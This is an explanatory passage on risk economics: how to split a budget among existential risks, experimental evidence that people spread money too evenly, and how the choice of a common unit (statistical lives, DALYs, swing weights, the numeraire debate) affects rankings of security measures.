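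vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

where c̄ is the average complacency of those k risks. The number k is as large as it can be while every one of these amounts is positive, and the remaining risks get nothing.

Suppose the budget is $100 million and the chances of surviving a plague, a war and an asteroid are 10%, 30% and 60%. Spending the whole budget on one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points for the plague, 40 for the war or 30 for the asteroid. The complacencies, measured in whole budgets, are then 0.5, 0.75 and 2. The rule gives $62.5 million to the plague, $37.5 million to the war and nothing to the asteroid.

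| Plan | Plague | War | Asteroid | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | $0 | $0 | $0 | 1.8% |
| Everything on the most addressable risk | $0 | $100m | $0 | 4.2% |
| Equal shares | $33.3m | $33.3m | $33.3m | 5.1% |
| Everything on the least survivable risk | $100m | $0 | $0 | 5.4% |
| Optimal rule | $62.5m | $37.5m | $0 | 6.1% |

Spending everything on the war is the worst of the four ways to spend the money, but we would choose it if we added up the reductions, because each dollar removes the most percentage points there. The optimal rule is to split the budget, even though returns are constant, because each rise in a survival probability makes the next rise of the same size proportionally smaller.

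### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues tested whether people find such allocations by intuition. They asked Americans recruited online to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disaster-prevention projects in each of six problems. All 2,072 people in the analysis had passed an attention check. In the first experiment, 783 participants read how much the money would reduce the probability of each disaster. In the second, 797 read how much it would raise the probability of avoiding the disaster, and another 492 read this along with the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that probability.

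Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 if one project gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal amounts. In the first experiment, the participants' allocations averaged 1.03, while the optimal allocations averaged 0.83. Averaging over people may explain some of this, because combining two groups that each favor a different project makes the money look evenly split.

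The participants also reacted too weakly to low chances of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people consider survival and addressability separately. The fitted weight on addressability was 2.39, compared with the 2.98 that best reproduced the optimal allocations. The fitted weight on survival was 0.97, only about a quarter of the 3.63 it should have been. With the right weights, the model came close to the optimal allocations, with a correlation of 0.87. So people might do reasonably well without calculating any ratio if they gave much more weight to the risks they were least likely to survive.

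Rewording the problem did not help. The weight on survival fell to 0.34 when the descriptions emphasised survival and was 0.40 when they included the multiplying factor, even though that factor is the proportional gain that determines the right answer. The factor seems to have confused people, because 59% of those who saw it failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other two groups. Elga and colleagues found no difference between the average allocations under the three wordings, but none was possible, because the three shares in every problem add up to 100% and so always average a third. The correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between the allocations under different wordings are better evidence that people divided the money in much the same way.

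Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so that nobody has to compare projects one by one. The last column of the table of plans does this. They did not test this format, and their participants were members of the public, who may not behave like policymakers.

### Small risks can still be added

The survival probabilities in the experiments ranged from 1% to 99%, so many of the problems were much bleaker than most real ones. In an online discussion of the study, a reader named Vasco pointed out to Elga that one of its examples, with disaster probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of survival. He argued that adding works well enough if no risk is above about 10%. Let two risks r₁ and r₂ fall by small amounts d₁ and d₂. The probability of surviving both then rises by

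(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂

If both risks are at most 10%, the two brackets are between 0.9 and 1, and the last term is tiny. The gain is therefore close to d₁ + d₂, the sum of the absolute reductions.

Elga agreed, noting that the philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point in *The Precipice*, and calculated the size of the error. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement to the 90% raises overall survival by 10% more than an equal improvement to the 99%. If the lower figure is 80%, the difference is about 24%. So if every risk is 10% or less, adding them up can misrank two measures only when their absolute reductions are within about 11% of each other, and few experts could estimate them that precisely.

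This holds for any number of small risks, because the probabilities of surviving the others cancel when an analyst compares two measures. But adding the risks overstates the total. Ten independent risks of 10% add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65%. Eliminating one of the ten raises the chance of survival from 34.9% to 38.7%, a gain of less than 4 percentage points. A defender who valued that measure at 10 points could still rank it correctly against the alternatives, but might pay more than twice what it is worth.

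## Choosing the common unit

All the losses added up in dollars so far had a price, but many harms don't. Suppose a city's metro operator must choose one of two measures that each cost $10 million a year. A backup signalling system would shorten breakdowns after a cyberattack, and bag checks at the busiest stations would stop some bombs. The table gives fictional figures for each measure's average yearly effects.

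| | Backup signalling | Bag checks |
|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided | $40 million | $10 million |
| Deaths avoided | 0 | 5 |
| Passengers' time saved | 1,000,000 hours | −500,000 hours |

The last figure is negative because the operator would make 60 million checks a year, and each would delay a passenger by 30 seconds. Neither measure is better in every row, so the operator can't rank them without exchange rates between dollars, deaths and hours. If V is the value of avoiding one death, in millions of dollars, and t is the value of an hour, in dollars, the totals in millions of dollars are

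Backup signalling = 40 + t

Bag checks = 10 − 0.5t + 5V

If an hour is worth $20, signalling is worth $60 million and the checks are worth five times the value of avoiding one death, so the checks rank first when that value is above $12 million. At the DHS lexicon's example value of $5 million, signalling ranks well ahead. At $14.2 million, a current official American value, the checks are worth $71 million and rank first, unless an hour is worth more than about $27.

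Costs outside the security budget also have to be converted into the common unit. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* cites safety rules that slow travel as one reason to put a value on delay. If the checks took station staff away from other work, the operator would have to value those hours too.

Privacy has no accepted price, but the operator may not need one. With time valued at $20 an hour and a death at $14.2 million, the checks come out ahead by $11 million a year, or about 18 cents per check. The operator only has to decide whether the loss of privacy from a bag search is worse than losing 18 cents.

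### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually derive the value of avoiding a death from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

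This value applies only to small risks. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) point out in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that there may be no amount of money that would compensate someone for a large increase in their immediate risk of death. The value also doesn't reflect whether people die one at a time or all at once, or how they die, although passengers may dread a bombing more than a road accident.

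A single figure also does not distinguish between younger and older victims. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 guidance valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million, and the commission withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026. Its Federal Register notice (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. The change can reverse a ranking. If one safety rule prevents three children's deaths and another prevents four adults' deaths at the same cost, the first ranks higher under the 2024 guidance and the second ranks higher now.

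### Years of healthy life

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) combine deaths, injuries and illnesses without using money. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a disability × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. If a bomb kills five people who would each have lived another 40 healthy years, it causes 200 DALYs. If it also leaves 100 people with injuries that last ten years and have a weight of 0.2, that adds another 200. The statin studies use QALYs, which apply the same idea to health gained instead of health lost.

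The disability weight is an exchange rate that somebody has to choose. DALYs also leave out property damage and lost service, so the metro operator can't choose using DALYs alone. *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) explains that health economists deal with this by keeping costs in dollars, but the analysis can't determine the highest acceptable cost per QALY.

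Adding up years also ignores who receives them. Giving one person 40 more years counts the same as giving 40 people one year each. Fleurbaey and Hammitt find this hard to reconcile with the usual reason for counting in years, which is that everyone is equally entitled to a long life. Someone who believes that should object when a few people die young while others live very long.

### Swing weights

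Multi-attribute utility can include any harm that people are able to compare. The analyst scores each harm from 0 at its worst plausible level to 1 at its best, then calculates

Total value = Σ wₖ × uₖ

where uₖ is the score for harm k and wₖ is its weight. To set the weights, an interviewer asks the decision-makers to imagine every harm at its worst level and choose the one they would most like to move to its best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it.

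Suppose the metro's managers give 100 points to reducing deaths from five to none and 80 to reducing damage from $40 million to nothing. If every death counts equally, and so does every dollar of damage, preventing a death is worth 20 points and preventing $1 million of damage is worth 2, so the managers value preventing a death at $10 million. If they still value an hour of passengers' time at $20, they should buy the signalling.

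The weights only make sense together with the ranges. If the worst case were ten deaths instead of five, the swing in deaths should get 200 points and damage should stay at 80. If managers still gave deaths 100 because they were thinking of how important safety is in general, they would halve the value of a death to $5 million without meaning to.

Swing weights reflect the values of whoever answers. The managers may care less about delays than passengers do, and the method can't correct for that. The simple weighted sum also assumes that the importance of one harm doesn't depend on the level of the others.

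### When people have different exchange rates

Once the operator has chosen one value for a death and one for an hour, it can count everything in dollars, deaths or hours without changing the ranking, as Kantor argued. But passengers may disagree about what an hour or a risk is worth, and economists have debated how the choice of unit affects the ranking in that case.

The Norwegian economist Kjell Arne Brekke started the dispute. In *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis* (1997), he argued that using money as the unit systematically favours the people who value money least. A two-person example in his earlier paper, *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?* (1993), shows how. A materialist thinks one unit of environmental quality is worth 0.01 units of money, while an environmentalist thinks it is worth 100. A project would improve the environment they share by one unit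 and cost each of them one unit of money.

| Net benefit | Materialist | Environmentalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In money | −0.99 | +99 | +49 |
| In environmental units | −99 | +0.99 | −49 |

Measured in money, the materialist pays 1 for something worth 0.01 to them, and the environmentalist pays 1 for something worth 100 to them. Measured in environmental units, the materialist gains 1 but gives up money worth 100, and the environmentalist gains 1 and gives up 0.01. The materialist loses and the environmentalist gains in either unit, but the gain exceeds the loss only when measured in money, so the choice of unit decides whether the project passes.

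An official who saw only the average couldn't detect this disagreement. If both people had valued the environment at 50, the average in money would also have been +49, but both would have gained and the project would have passed in either unit.

The algebra shows why the cancellation fails. Let mᵢ be person i's net benefit in money and vᵢ the amount of money that person would give for one unit of the good. Then

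Total in units of the good = Σ mᵢ / vᵢ

If everyone has the same v, it cancels out of the comparison. Otherwise, changing the unit rescales each person by a different factor. The same problem arose when an analyst averaged estimates that experts had inflated by different factors.

### How much the unit changed in real surveys

Brekke also applied the idea to a Norwegian survey about halving air pollution from cars. Respondents would pay 685 kroner each on average, so the project passes in money units if it costs less than that per person. In environmental units, it passes only if it costs less than 31 kroner per person.

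Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, published by Statistics Norway, made the same comparison with seven valuation studies, mostly about preserving places for recreation. They assumed that everyone pays an equal share. In money, the highest acceptable cost per person is the average willingness to pay, or WTP. In environmental units, someone who must pay C needs an improvement C/WTP times as large as the one on offer to break even. The project therefore passes only if the average of these requirements is less than 1. The ratio between the two limits is

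Limit in money / Limit in environmental units = average of WTP × average of (1/WTP)

The ratio is 1 if everyone would pay the same amount and higher otherwise. Across 18 groups of respondents, it ranged from about 2 to 307, even after Medin and colleagues left out everyone who refused to pay or offered nothing. When they instead assumed those people would pay 5% of the smallest positive offer in their survey, the ratio ranged from 23 to 22,434.

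The largest ratios depend heavily on a few tiny offers. Suppose nine people would each pay $10 and a tenth person would pay $0.05. The ratio is 18.8, but it falls to 1 without the tenth person. In one real group of more than 1,700 positive offers, removing the smallest reduced the ratio from 11 to 5.9. A very low offer may be a protest or a misunderstanding, so the ratios near 2 are safer evidence than those in the hundreds. Even a ratio of 2 halves the maximum acceptable cost of a project.

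A large ratio doesn't always change the decision. One project would have cost each household $43 to $65 a year. The limit was $111 to $132 with money as the unit, and $85 to $97 with environmental units when people who offered nothing were left out, so the project passed with either unit. But when Medin and colleagues counted those people at 5% of the smallest offer, the limit fell to $1.30 and the project failed. The treatment of zero offers mattered more here than the choice of unit. Medin and colleagues claim only that the usual choice of money needs a defence, not that environmental units are better.

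### Replies to Brekke

Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replied that the unit makes no difference if the analysis is done properly. Drèze (1998), in *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, accepted that the unit can matter when analysts add up net benefits without weights, and took this as another reason not to add them up that way. He saw no plausible alternative to distributional weights, which count a dollar for more if it goes to someone who benefits more from it.

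In Brekke's two-person example, weighting each person's gain or loss by the wellbeing an extra unit gives them removes the problem. Suppose an extra unit of money adds 100 units of wellbeing for the materialist and 1 for the environmentalist, while an extra unit of environment adds 1 and 100. The materialist's weighted loss plus the environmentalist's weighted gain is −0.99 × 100 + 99 × 1 in money, and −99 × 1 + 0.99 × 100 in environmental units. Both totals are zero, so the project is neither good nor bad overall, whichever unit the analyst uses.

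The weights are hard to know. Nobody can observe that money does the materialist 100 times as much good as it does the environmentalist, and Johansson concedes that this is a "formidable problem" for any project that affects more than one person. The replies answer Brekke in principle, but his objection still applies when an analyst has no weights and just adds up dollars.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt favor using weights and add that, with unweighted sums, a change can pass and then its reversal can pass too. Suppose Ann has an income of $30,000 a year and will live to 80, while Bob has $50,000 a year and will live to 60. Both value a life by multiplying annual income by length, so both prefer Bob's. If a policy would swap their situations, Ann would pay up to $10,000 a year for it, because $40,000 × 60 equals $30,000 × 80. Bob would need $7,500 a year in compensation, because $37,500 × 80 equals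 $50,000 × 60. Ann's amount is $2,500 a year more than Bob's, so the swap passes. Afterward, each is in the other's original position, so swapping back passes by the same amount.

Weights prevent such cycles only if they change with people's circumstances. Fleurbaey and Hammitt define each person's weight as the product of two numbers: how much an extra unit of the numeraire adds to the person's wellbeing, and how much society values an increase in that wellbeing. Changing the numeraire changes the first number and the person's net benefit in opposite directions, so for small changes the two effects cancel. The second number is a moral judgement that no survey can settle. The British government suggests weights that, according to Hammitt, are inversely proportional to income raised to the power of 1.3. A pound then counts about two and a half times as much for someone with half the income.

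Official agencies often avoid the dispute by using one exchange rate for everyone. An example adapted from Hammitt shows the effect. One group would pay $50,000 for an extra year of life, and a richer group of the same size would pay $200,000. Policy A gives the first group three extra years, and policy B gives the second group one. Either policy would cost each group $90,000.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
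|---|---|---|
| Each group's own rate, in dollars | −$30,000 | +$20,000 |
| Each group's own rate, in years of life | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| One rate of $100,000, in dollars | +$120,000 | −$80,000 |
| One rate of $100,000, in years of life | +1.2 | −0.8 |

With separate conversion rates, B ranks higher in dollars and A ranks higher in years. With a single rate, A ranks higher in both. Kantor and Brekke are both right about their own cases, because the conversion rate cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for everyone.

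However, a single rate still makes two value judgements. It counts a year of life equally for both groups, although the richer group would pay four times as much for it. It also counts a dollar of cost equally, although a dollar probably matters more to the poorer group. Most people would accept the first judgement more readily than the second.

### Homeland security without a single unit

The National Research Council advised DHS in 2010 against an integrated analysis of all its risks, which would convert every risk to a common unit. It considered this impractical and likely to mislead for risks as different as terrorism and natural disasters. It recommended a comparative analysis, which sets the risks side by side in their own units.

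Even with an agreed value for a death, terrorism and natural hazards would be hard to compare, because terrorists adapt, the social effects of an attack are hard to predict, and analysts use different methods for different hazards. Banks can add up their risks partly because they have a shared measure, economic capital, which is the money a firm needs to survive its worst outcomes. The National Research Council found no equivalent for DHS. It pointed instead to companies outside finance, which often track several measures, such as the time needed to restore operations and the extra staff required.

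A common score can also make measures look comparable when nobody has established how much one is worth relative to another. DHS staff showed the reviewers an index of protective measures that gave 71 to a high metal fence with barbed wire and 13 to a six-foot wooden one. According to the National Research Council, nobody present could say whether the ratio of 71 to 13 meant anything, yet the presentation went on to compare other measures on the same index.

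The reviewers were more hopeful about comparing countermeasures than about comparing risks. Trained public health staff, for example, help with both a biological attack and a flu pandemic. If two such programmes offer the same protection against every hazard, DHS can choose the cheaper one. The National Research Council wanted analysts who use a weighted sum to also report the separate figures for deaths, costs and other effects, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own.

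In many of the remaining choices, one programme saves more lives and another saves more money. The National Research Council would leave these to the judgement of DHS's leaders. This avoids false precision, but the leaders must still trade lives against money. If the metro operator buys the signalling and values an hour at $20, it implicitly values avoiding a death at less than $12 million. Showing leaders this figure would let them check whether they agree with it, without requiring a single unit for everything.

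RAND has studied a way to compare risks in which people weigh different kinds of harm themselves, without explicitly converting them to a common unit. In the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, participants read separate descriptions of each hazard's deaths, economic damage and other effects, then rank the hazards and discuss their rankings with a group. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared deliberative rankings of homeland security risks with rankings from a nationally representative survey, whose respondents relied more on quick impressions. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

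That is a good reason to prefer deliberation to a quick poll, but it doesn't show that the participants' trade-offs were right. The participants also ranked risks rather than countermeasures. To choose between the signalling and the bag checks, they would have to rank the measures, knowing what each one costs.
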